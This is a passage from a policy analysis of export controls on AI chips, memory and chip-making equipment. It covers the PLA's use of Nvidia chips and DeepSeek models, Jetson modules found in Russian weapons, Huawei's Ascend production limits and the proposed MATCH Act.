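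Most smuggled chips therefore probably go to civilian users, although nobody has measured the military share directly. Even a small military share could matter a great deal. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, so a military laboratory with 5,600 H100s would have more than enough to do the same. So the PLA could be well supplied even if the authorities stopped most of the smuggling.

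### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denies that the PLA depends on its products. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, such as Nvidia's accelerators). The company says that China has enough domestic chips for its military, with millions to spare, and that an army can make little use of restricted products without support, software or maintenance. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk.

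Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips to China, but parts of this argument are sound. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many PLA requests require domestic technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and told Reuters that the military was making more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters couldn't independently confirm this. Such a shift would fit Beijing's wider campaign against foreign chips, and an army has more reason than most buyers to worry about hidden weaknesses in an enemy's product.

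However, a requirement to buy Chinese products doesn't always keep American chips out, because a server from an approved Chinese brand counts as domestic on paper even if it has Nvidia accelerators inside. WireScreen found military units that wanted such servers.

Nvidia's comparison with the United States is also weak. The company says it would be "nonsensical" for the American military to use Chinese technology, but the Pentagon kept the Chinese magnets in its F-35 radars. Armies often use foreign parts they would rather avoid when the alternative is slower, worse or more expensive. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that PLA units ask for Nvidia chips because nobody makes better ones and there aren't enough Huawei chips.

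Neither side can determine from public records how much the PLA relies on American hardware. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents don't let them assess the scale of use. The records show that some units kept asking for American chips for years after the ban, which is hard to explain if Chinese chips were always as good and as easy to get. But if Nvidia is right about China's spare capacity, the PLA could run its systems on Chinese chips, and a ban on American ones would have little effect on its hardware.

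### Models trained by civilian companies

Nvidia's reply addresses chips that the PLA buys, but not chips that civilian companies use to train models. The PLA can obtain those models without owning any American accelerators.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China and that exporters could ship there without a licence until October 2023. It then built a reasoning model called R1 on top of V3 and, in January 2025, published R1's weights for anyone to download. A PLA contractor can copy those weights onto its own server, and none of these steps has to break an American export rule.

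R1 needs few chips to run compared with the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3. Its 671 billion weights fill about 671 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits each, and eight of Nvidia's H20s have 768 gigabytes between them. That is probably why the PLA asked for at least eight H20s to run R1 in three requests described in Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*.

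PLA units have asked for DeepSeek's models in many settings. McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for these systems:

- a control system for groups of unmanned vehicles;
- a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions;
- tools for propaganda and "psychological attack";
- a system for translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison.

Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, compared with one for Alibaba's Qwen. In February 2025, the state arms company Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that it said was powered by DeepSeek.

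As with chips, a request for a model doesn't prove that the system works or that soldiers use it. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Reuters couldn't verify the claim, and speed alone wouldn't show that the assessments were good. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, some powerful institutions within the PLA support using DeepSeek, while others are sceptical.

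The PLA can nonetheless obtain models much more reliably than chips. A supplier may fail to find 16 H100s, but anyone can download a model that has been published for free. Even a perfect ban on military purchases of American chips would leave the PLA with access to everything that Chinese companies publish or agree to sell to it.

Those companies can also use chips outside China. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, used Nvidia chips in data centres there, and planned to take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). ByteDance and Alibaba also train models on American chips in other countries, as Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes. A company may have no military customers when it trains a model.

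McFaul and Bresnick conclude that if the PLA uses the models of China's leading civilian companies, the way to slow the PLA is to slow those companies by restricting the chips available to China as a whole. This is a much broader aim than keeping chips from the military, and most of the burden falls on civilians.

Whether restricting American chips would work depends on what Chinese developers could do without them. The Wire China cites research by Epoch AI that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. This is strong evidence that developers preferred Western hardware while they could get it, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have managed without it, perhaps a year or two later and at greater cost. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, reportedly already trains language models on Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports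 that DeepSeek and others trained their models partly on the outputs of American models, a shortcut known as distillation. Limiting chips makes this shortcut more valuable.

The benefit of chip controls also depends on how good a model the PLA needs. A better model would probably help a lot with offensive cyber operations, so delaying the next generation could matter there. But published models can already translate, write documents and compare images. The PLA has those models now, and a tighter limit on chips in 2027 wouldn't take them away.

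## Military AI that runs on uncontrolled processors

US law doesn't treat every processor that can run a published model as an AI chip. Russia has put small Nvidia computers into at least four kinds of drone and missile, and the computers' performance is far below the limits in 3A090, the export-control entry for advanced chips. How much a ban on accelerators can limit military AI therefore depends on the task.

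### Computing needs by task

| Job | Military example | Typical hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | A general model for planning or hacking | Thousands of accelerators for weeks or months |
| Running a large model | Summarising reports for a headquarters | One or more eight-chip servers |
| Training or adapting a small model | Teaching software to recognise vehicles | Anything from a gaming card to a few servers |
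| Running a small model | Choosing an aim point inside a drone | A module smaller than a bank card |

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that a model built for one military purpose does that job better than a general one. It adds that military uses of AI at the time fell below the US policy threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Its examples include Lavender, an Israeli targeting system that isn't a large general model. The argument is convincing for picking out vehicles in a video, but less so for planning or hacking, which draw on much broader knowledge.

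Developers often train small models on data-centre chips anyway, because it's quicker. BusinessWorld reports that the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent in June 2025 for a system that detects targets in remote-sensing images, and that the university said it had trained the system on A100s. Without A100s, the university could probably have done the same work more slowly on weaker chips.

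### An embedded module against the threshold

The Jetson Orin is a family of small computers that Nvidia sells for robots, cameras and other machines that can't rely on a data centre. According to Nvidia, the 16-gigabyte Orin NX performs up to 157 trillion operations a second and draws 10 to 40 watts. That figure includes the speed gained by skipping zeros, which total processing performance (TPP) excludes. For the larger AGX Orin, RDP's *NVIDIA Jetson Deep Dive* lists 275 trillion operations a second with the gain and 138 trillion without it. The table is based on the assumption that the gain also doubles the advertised speed of the Orin NX and of the T5000, a newer module for robots.

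| Processor | Advertised speed (trillions a second) | Without skipped zeros | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin NX 16GB | 157 | about 79 | 8 | about 630 |
| AGX Orin | 275 | 138 | 8 | about 1,100 |
| Jetson T5000 | 2,070 | about 1,035 | 4 | about 4,140 |
| H200 | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

Every test in 3A090 requires a TPP of at least 1,600, so both Orin modules are exempt whatever their performance density. *Jetson ECCN codes*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, lists an older Jetson module under 5A992.c, the entry for mass-market products with encryption. According to the eCFR, the official online text of US regulations, goods in that entry face only anti-terrorism controls, which affect few countries, unless they reach the 3A090 limits.

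The T5000 comes closer to being controlled. Its TPP is about 4,140, so its logic die would have to be more than three times the size of the H200's for it to fall below the density tests. It is exempt only because Nvidia markets it for robots and its TPP is under 4,800. A successor 16% faster would lose that exemption.

TPP also doesn't measure how well a module runs a large language model. To produce each word, the processor has to read all the weights it uses from memory. A model that uses 100 billion weights at 8 bits each would fit in the T5000's 128 gigabytes of memory, so a robot could run it, but slowly. Nvidia lists the module's memory bandwidth as 273 gigabytes a second, so it could read those weights fewer than three times a second, compared with 48 times for an H200.

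Training large models on uncontrolled processors is much harder than running them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. Matching their peak arithmetic would take over 50,000 Orin NX modules, which lack the fast connections that let data-centre chips work as one system.

### What investigators found in Russian weapons

In July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, people launched the drone towards the station, but onboard software chose the final aim point. The developers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The attack is better evidence that the software can choose a target on its own than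 that it can hit one accurately, because the drone struck an apartment building on its way and exploded near people sheltering below.

The drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Its targeting ran on board, so Ukraine had no pilot link to jam. The Russians hadn't encrypted the module, so investigators could read its terrain images and the list of objects the drone was to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that modules from the recovered drones were Jetson Orins.

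Ukrainian investigators have also linked the Orin to the V2U drone, the Shahed MS001 drone and the S-71M cruise missile. The V2U probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. This would help where Ukrainian jamming blocks satellite navigation.

The evidence on the missile is weaker. Levytska (2026) reports in *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* that Defence Intelligence of Ukraine said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* identifies the module as probably an Orin NX, which a German shop sells for €685, and dates its packaging to March 2025. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* dates it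 to October 2025. Either date is at least three years after the full-scale invasion, so the module can't have come from a pre-war stockpile.

Nvidia says the modules aren't available in Russia or designed for military purposes, and that it can't track them after sale. This is plausible for a product that students can buy second-hand, and it means Nvidia can do little to keep a few thousand of them from an army.

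Most of the foreign parts in Russian weapons are unrelated to AI. *Foreign components in weapons*, a War & Sanctions database that Ukrainian military intelligence runs, gives the newest count.

| Date | Foreign parts | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 4,876 | 170 |
| August 2026 | 5,816 | 202 |
| 30 September 2026 | 6,107 | 208 |

The June 2025 figures are from War & Sanctions' *Components in the aggressor's weapon*, and the August 2026 figures are from B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*. The number of parts per weapon has stayed at about 29, so the total has grown because investigators have examined more weapons, and this growth isn't evidence that Russia is importing more. Counts for a single weapon can also vary a lot. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, reported 96 foreign parts in a Geran-4 drone in September 2026, and the foreign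 minister said "more than 46" two months later, according to UNN's *Russia receives foreign components for the production of missiles and drones*.

Outside investigators found the same pattern as Ukraine, which has an interest in blaming foreign suppliers. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, identified more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian makers earlier in the war. It also found that the Kh-101 missile and the Ka-52 helicopter share parts of the same on-board computer.

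Manufacturing dates are more useful than totals because they show that Russia still gets new electronics more than four years into the war, sometimes within months of their manufacture. In the Geran-4 that Vlasiuk described, seven parts were made in 2026, according to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. An Iskander-M ballistic missile from July 2026 had 147 foreign parts, at least 21 of them made in 2025.

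### The Common High Priority List

The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up the Common High Priority List to keep such parts from Russia. They already restricted these goods, and the list shows exporters, banks and customs officers which shipments to check first. It groups 50 six-digit HS codes by priority. The first group contains the four codes for integrated circuits, including 8542.31, the broad code for processors and controllers.

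That breadth is a weakness when a government wants to stop only advanced chips. It's much less of a problem against Russia, because the sanctioning countries are willing to cut off civilian buyers too, and a missile may need an ordinary converter more than a fast processor. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, found that 78% of the parts it identified in the Iskander-M missile's inertial navigation system were of US origin, according to B4Ukraine. These parts convert signals and manage power, for example, so a performance limit like TPP would be useless for controlling them.

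The measured effect of sanctions on Russia's supply is modest. The KSE Institute estimated that the value of Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 was about 10% below its pre-sanctions level. Smuggled parts usually cost more, so the number of parts probably fell further. In a simulation of a US–China conflict, Alekseev and Lin find that reshipping through third countries halves the effect of trade policy. Much of Russia's supply also arrives through third countries.

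Russia has also changed suppliers. Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* reports that Vlasiuk also spoke cautiously of a significant drop in the Iskander's accuracy. One Russian military channel suggested firing up to three missiles at each target to compensate. If the drop is real, the controls may have increased the number of missiles Russia needs to destroy a target, even though they haven't stopped production. But Vlasiuk is an interested party, and a drop in accuracy could have other causes.

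The computer in the Kinzhal missile is better evidence that some parts are hard to replace. In 2023 Russia was replacing Texas Instruments processors with its own chips. A newer computer, from a missile shot down in May 2026, has American processors again. According to Vlasiuk, as reported by UNIAN, the Russian chips hadn't worked well enough. One of the newer computer's boards carries a processor marked 1986 and AMD chips made in 1996, so an army can depend on foreign parts that are decades old.

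### Training models below the threshold

The argument that chip controls can't hold back AI extends to large models. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, argue that better software makes up for weaker hardware. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent published in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, chips that Nvidia could then sell to China without a licence.

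Tencent used several methods to get more out of these chips. Hunyuan-Large sends each word through only some of its sub-networks, which reduces the arithmetic. Much of its training uses 16-bit numbers, which are faster to process than 32-bit ones. Microsoft's DeepSpeed software splits the model across many chips, so no single chip has to hold all of it. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on a standard H100.

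Gupta and colleagues checked Tencent's code for signs of which chips it used. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a direct link between chips that Nvidia officially supports only in data-centre products. These clues can't distinguish an H20 from an A100 or H100, so the claim about H20s depends on Tencent's own statement. That statement is more credible because Tencent openly named restricted A100s as the hardware for another model.

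The paper shows that training on H20s is possible, but not that it's cheap. It puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's. Matching the peak arithmetic performance of 1,000 H100s would take about 6,700 H20s, and the paper doesn't report how many Tencent used or for how long. American developers can use the same methods on faster chips, so better software lets more buyers reach a given level of ability but doesn't necessarily close the gap between the United States and China.

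DeepSeek's V3 supports the argument about useful models, because it was trained on H800s, which met the 2022 limits. The prediction that sellers would keep designing chips to fit new limits also has some support. When the October 2023 rules restricted the RTX 4090, a gaming card that scores about 5,285 TPP, Nvidia made the 4090D. The new card stays under the 4,800 limit for consumer cards, according to PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China*.

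Policy has since moved away from relying on thresholds alone. The US government first restricted the H20, then made licences possible for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. A Chinese company with licensed H200s has less need to fit a model onto weak chips. But the argument still holds for small projects, because adapting a published model can take just one server, and programmers have removed a software lock that stopped RTX 4090s from exchanging data directly.

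Gupta and colleagues propose that the government decide which uses are harmful, then train models on restricted hardware to see what a foreign developer could achieve. This would be a good way to measure the limits of chip controls, but it wouldn't stop anyone from developing a harmful model.

### What a control on accelerators can reach

Supporters of the controls reply that the most capable models still need large data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. Allowing sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, would reduce the ratio to less than four. Smuggling is already large, so 31 is too high as a forecast, but the comparison shows how much export policy could change total computing.

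Greater total computing power matters most where an army competes directly with another side's AI. A drone's software needs to recognise a fuel tank, and a better American model doesn't make the tank harder to recognise. In cyber operations, a defender with a better model can find and repair weaknesses before an attacker's older model finds them. Planning is probably somewhere in between. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that US restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". He had little reason to exaggerate the harm, but his remark doesn't identify which research suffered.

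A ban on finished accelerators can therefore slow the training of large models for hacking and planning if it also limits the supply to civilian developers. It can also limit how much intelligence an army processes at once. One server might translate intercepted messages for a small team, but translating all the traffic from a long front would take many servers. This limit is weaker if the government can take servers from civilian users in a crisis.

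The ban can't do much about the Molniya. Its developers could have used gaming cards to train the software to recognise propane tanks, and each new drone needs only a copy of that software and another module. To stop production, governments would have to cut off the modules or other parts that Russia can't replace, and these are mostly ordinary electronics.

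## Controls on chip dies, memory and chip-making equipment

A ban on selling accelerators to China doesn't stop China from making its own. Huawei's Ascend chips are the most important Chinese accelerators, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To limit that production, governments have to control the chips' parts or the machines that make those parts.

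The count overstates how close Huawei is to Nvidia. Huawei's newest model, the Ascend 950, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, half that of an H200. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output for 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. But Huawei's output is still about 430 times the computing power DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so a small part of it could meet a lot of the PLA's needs.

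### Foreign parts in a Chinese chip

In October 2025 the Canadian research firm TechInsights reported that it had taken apart several Ascend 910Cs, then Huawei's leading AI chip, and found logic dies made by TSMC and an older type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplied by Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

The dies reached Huawei even though the foreign direct product rule has restricted what foreign factories can make for the company since 2020. Epoch AI says Huawei got around the rule in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at more than 2.9 million dies. Each 910C needs two, so this was enough for roughly 1.45 million chips at most. Notebookcheck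 reports that TSMC responded to the teardown by saying that the die was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since halted production. The teardown is therefore weak evidence that TSMC was still supplying Huawei in 2025.

Most of the memory was legal to export when it shipped. After months of press reports that restrictions on HBM were coming, BIS announced them on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese buyers obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the stacks, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

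A control on finished accelerators wouldn't have covered either purchase. But a control on parts can also fail, as it did with the dies, if the factory doesn't find out who is behind an order. The problem with the memory rule was that BIS announced it before it took effect. If it had taken effect immediately, Huawei would have had a much smaller stockpile to build chips from in 2025 and 2026.

### Logic dies

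BIS now requires foreign factories to presume that an advanced processor needs a licence, so Huawei has to rely mainly on SMIC for Ascend dies. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* describes SMIC as the only Chinese contract manufacturer that can mass-produce processors on a 7-nanometre (nm) process. Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors.

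SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on its N+3 process. Epoch AI puts the density of N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half that of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3 found the process 38% less dense than Intel's best (James 2026, *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*).

SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints the finest layers in several passes with older machines. Each pass takes time and can introduce errors. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders estimate only about 40% of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80%.

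A large die is more likely to contain a flaw than a small one. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. With the same density of flaws, about 35% of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only about 18% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. That is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller when it moved from TSMC to SMIC.

SMIC's capacity for advanced wafers is uncertain. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that it would be able to process 45,000 a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, and 60,000 in 2026. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, puts advanced output across all Chinese chipmakers at only about 30,000 a month in 2025 and reports that they plan to exceed 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes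 an intermediate goal of 100,000 after two years of expansion. Whether China can meet these goals depends mostly on how many chip-making machines it can buy or build.

Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. If so, that left more of SMIC's capacity for Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

### High-bandwidth memory

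CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, is China's best hope of replacing the foreign HBM it can no longer legally buy. HBM is built from DRAM, which is ordinary computer memory.

CXMT can make good DRAM, but stacking it into HBM is much harder. An HBM maker grinds memory dies thin, cuts thousands of tiny holes through them, fills the holes with copper, and bonds the dies into a stack. One bad layer or bond can ruin the stack. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that 20% to 30% of CXMT's newest HBM works, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, it performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. TrendForce reports that CXMT has begun producing this HBM on a small scale and plans a large expansion in 2027.

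Epoch AI's model uses forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and is forecast to devote 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so most of the 2026 increase comes too late for that year's chips. Allowing for this delay cuts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of accelerators with Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

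Smugglers also supply China with some HBM. Patel and colleagues describe one method, shipping chips that didn't work but had HBM attached. Epoch AI estimates the amount smuggled from unexplained jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue, but calls the estimate highly speculative.

### Packaging

Packaging is the tier where China depends least on foreign companies. Western chip companies have sent packaging work to China for decades, and Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have become large and experienced. They can also still buy many of the machines. Epoch AI lists the tools needed for hybrid bonding, which stacks dies with direct copper connections. Of these, the United States controls the machines that fill the vertical holes with metal and some of those that cut the holes, but not those that align, bond and inspect the dies.

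This gap will matter more as Huawei runs out of other ways to improve its chips. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its Ascend chips by 2028, but SMIC's next process would fit only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre, so most of the gain would have to come from putting more or larger dies in each package.

Huawei also plans to stack one logic die on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips in 2026, and the first Ascend to use the method is due in 2030. Both dies in a stack have to work, which makes the method very difficult with large dies. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will work. With 800-square-millimetre dies and the same density of flaws, only about 1% of stacks will. Most of the tools for a two-layer stack are not export-controlled, but Epoch AI expects the controlled tools to matter more when Huawei tries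 to raise yields or add a third layer.

### Which input sets the limit

Every accelerator needs both dies and memory. If Huawei has enough dies for D chips and enough memory for M chips, it can make only the smaller number:

output = min(D, M)

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that China could make dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They expected CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks of HBM. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so without foreign memory, China could make only about 250,000 of the chips.

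Memory limits output in this case. If SMIC doubled its supply of dies to 10 million chips' worth, output would still be 250,000 chips, but it would rise to 500,000 if CXMT doubled its supply of memory. Smuggling in 800,000 stacks of HBM would add 100,000 chips, while smuggling in dies would add none. A tighter control on dies would have no effect on output until it removed about 95% of the original 5 million chips' worth.

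Huawei's actual output in 2026 looks very different from that forecast. Epoch AI's central estimate has these parts:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

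The forecast for chips with Chinese HBM was almost exactly right. Foreign HBM lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and Huawei found a way to build half of its chips without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched from memory. It keeps its scarce HBM for chips that generate the answers, where memory speed matters more.

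The formula therefore holds only for a fixed design. A shortage of one input gives the designer a reason to use less of it, even though this lowers performance somewhat. The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which has the same logic dies.

Sources disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Tom's Hardware says that a card built on the chip carries 112 gigabytes of it, and Huawei says it designs its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer. Epoch AI thinks the memory is not HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies. Epoch AI's view fits the supply figures better, because HBM for 750,000 more chips would require China to have a large source that nobody has identified. A teardown of the 950PR could settle the question.

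Some people in the industry think dies are a tighter limit than memory. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the main problem for Chinese AI chips from 2026 to 2028 would be a shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity, according to 聯合新聞網. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design, though that doesn't settle whether memory is tighter still.

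A rough calculation suggests that Huawei doesn't need much of SMIC's capacity. A standard wafer holds about 143 dies of the 950's size. If 40% of them work, each wafer yields 57 good dies, enough for 28 chips with two dies each. At that rate, the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would take a little over 3,000 wafers a month, which is 5% to 10% of the estimates of advanced capacity. But phone chips and other companies' accelerators use the same factories, and only some of SMIC's advanced lines may be able to run N+3.

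Each view could be right about a different chip. HBM clearly limits the 950DT. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR doesn't need HBM, so its output may depend on dies or packaging. Huawei was expected to make too few 950PRs as well, and TrendForce reports that the price of a 950PR card rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000.

Memory won't always be the main constraint on Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. By then, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would have fallen from 73-fold to 11-fold, and Huawei's weaker chips would account for more of the gap. In the longer run, both limits depend on equipment controls, because CXMT needs machines to make more HBM and SMIC needs better lithography machines to make stronger chips.

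### Chip-making equipment

The October 2022 equipment rules cover Chinese factories that make advanced chips. BIS originally defined advanced chips to include logic chips at 16 nm or below and DRAM at 18 nm or below, according to CSIS. But the United States made only 41% of the world's chip-making equipment by value added in 2024, compared with 24% each for Europe and Japan, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

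The most disputed machines are ASML's immersion lithography tools, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water under the lens to print finer patterns. The Netherlands already requires licences for several models. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, says the United States first licensed two of the older models. In September 2024 the Dutch government updated its controls and took over the licensing. Patel and colleagues write that one of those models, the NXT:1980, can make 7 nm chips, and that some SMIC factories could still buy it in 2025.

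Japan has controlled some lithography machines since July 2023, but its controls on other tools are narrower than the American ones. Epoch AI notes that tools for cutting vertical holes through memory dies are controlled when America's Lam Research sells them, but not when Tokyo Electron does. CXMT needs this kind of tool to make HBM. Tokyo Electron can therefore still sell China machines for making HBM, even though the United States has banned sales of HBM itself.

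Delays in allied controls create another gap. Patel and colleagues say that the United States routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules and expects their governments to write similar ones. The allied rules often come six months later or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines. Hindustan Times reports one estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

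CSIS found that allies generally have the legal power to control chips and equipment that aren't on the multilateral lists, though many lack the stronger American tools. Their willingness to act and capacity to enforce controls therefore matter as much as the law. The Dutch government has acted under American pressure before. During Trump's first term, an EUV machine bound for China had too little American content for the de minimis rule to cover it. According to Amuse on X, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the Dutch licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

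China is replacing some foreign tools quickly. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China has risen from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. China is much further behind in lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says China has no domestic equivalent of ASML's immersion machines for high-volume production, and nobody has confirmed that its own candidate is being used in a factory. Analysts cited by the Wall Street Journal think China will need at least ten years to catch up with current EUV technology. Epoch AI expects SMIC to be unable to go beyond a 5 nm equivalent until at least the end of the decade.

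### Parts, spares and servicing

A lithography machine needs regular maintenance, replacement parts and software updates, so controls on servicing can affect machines that China already has. American toolmakers can't service advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, even when their governments would no longer let them sell the same machine.

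Withdrawing that service would probably reduce output gradually as parts wore out. It could also help Chinese competitors. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym told Hindustan Times that a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, would probably take over the machines. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take some of the machines apart and study their data.

China's own toolmakers also rely on parts, many of which they still import. As these companies win more of the Chinese market, a ban on finished foreign machines covers less of what Chinese factories buy. The gap is similar to the one in the Ascend 910C, a Chinese product whose most important parts were foreign.

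The United States has tried to close this gap by requiring licences, since October 2022, for many goods that Chinese companies would use to build chip-making equipment. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also called for controls on the machines' subsystems. Patel and colleagues support this, but warn that suppliers in countries without matching controls can keep selling. They cite VAT Group, a Swiss company that makes vacuum parts for the leading Western toolmakers.

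Many of these parts are hard to control, mainly because they have a wide range of buyers. A vacuum valve can go into a machine that makes AI chips, solar panels or screens. Suppose a Swiss company sells 1,000 valves a year to a Chinese toolmaker, which puts 50 of them into machines for advanced chip factories. The Swiss company knows its customer but not where each machine will go. A licensing officer would have to either block all 1,000 valves to stop those 50 or trust the toolmaker's word about where they end up. The toolmaker could also stockpile valves far more easily than a chip factory can stockpile lithography machines.

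Allied suppliers would bear much of the cost, often by losing sales that their own governments consider harmless. Controls are much easier to justify for parts with few makers and few other uses, such as the lenses in a lithography machine. A Chinese toolmaker can't easily replace such a part, and the supplier would lose fewer harmless sales.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would require the US government to negotiate with allies over controls on chip-making equipment. If they didn't adopt equivalent rules, the government would have to impose American controls on their companies' equipment. ChinaTalk notes that the bill would also write existing equipment controls into law, so that a president couldn't drop them without Congress.

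The bill would cover all immersion DUV machines going to China. An amendment removed an earlier version's blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, which cut material at very low temperatures. The version introduced in April 2026 names five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Naming companies is meant to stop them from buying tools for an older factory and moving them to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains. Naming CXMT would also fill a gap. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that the company, China's best hope for HBM, wasn't on the Entity List.

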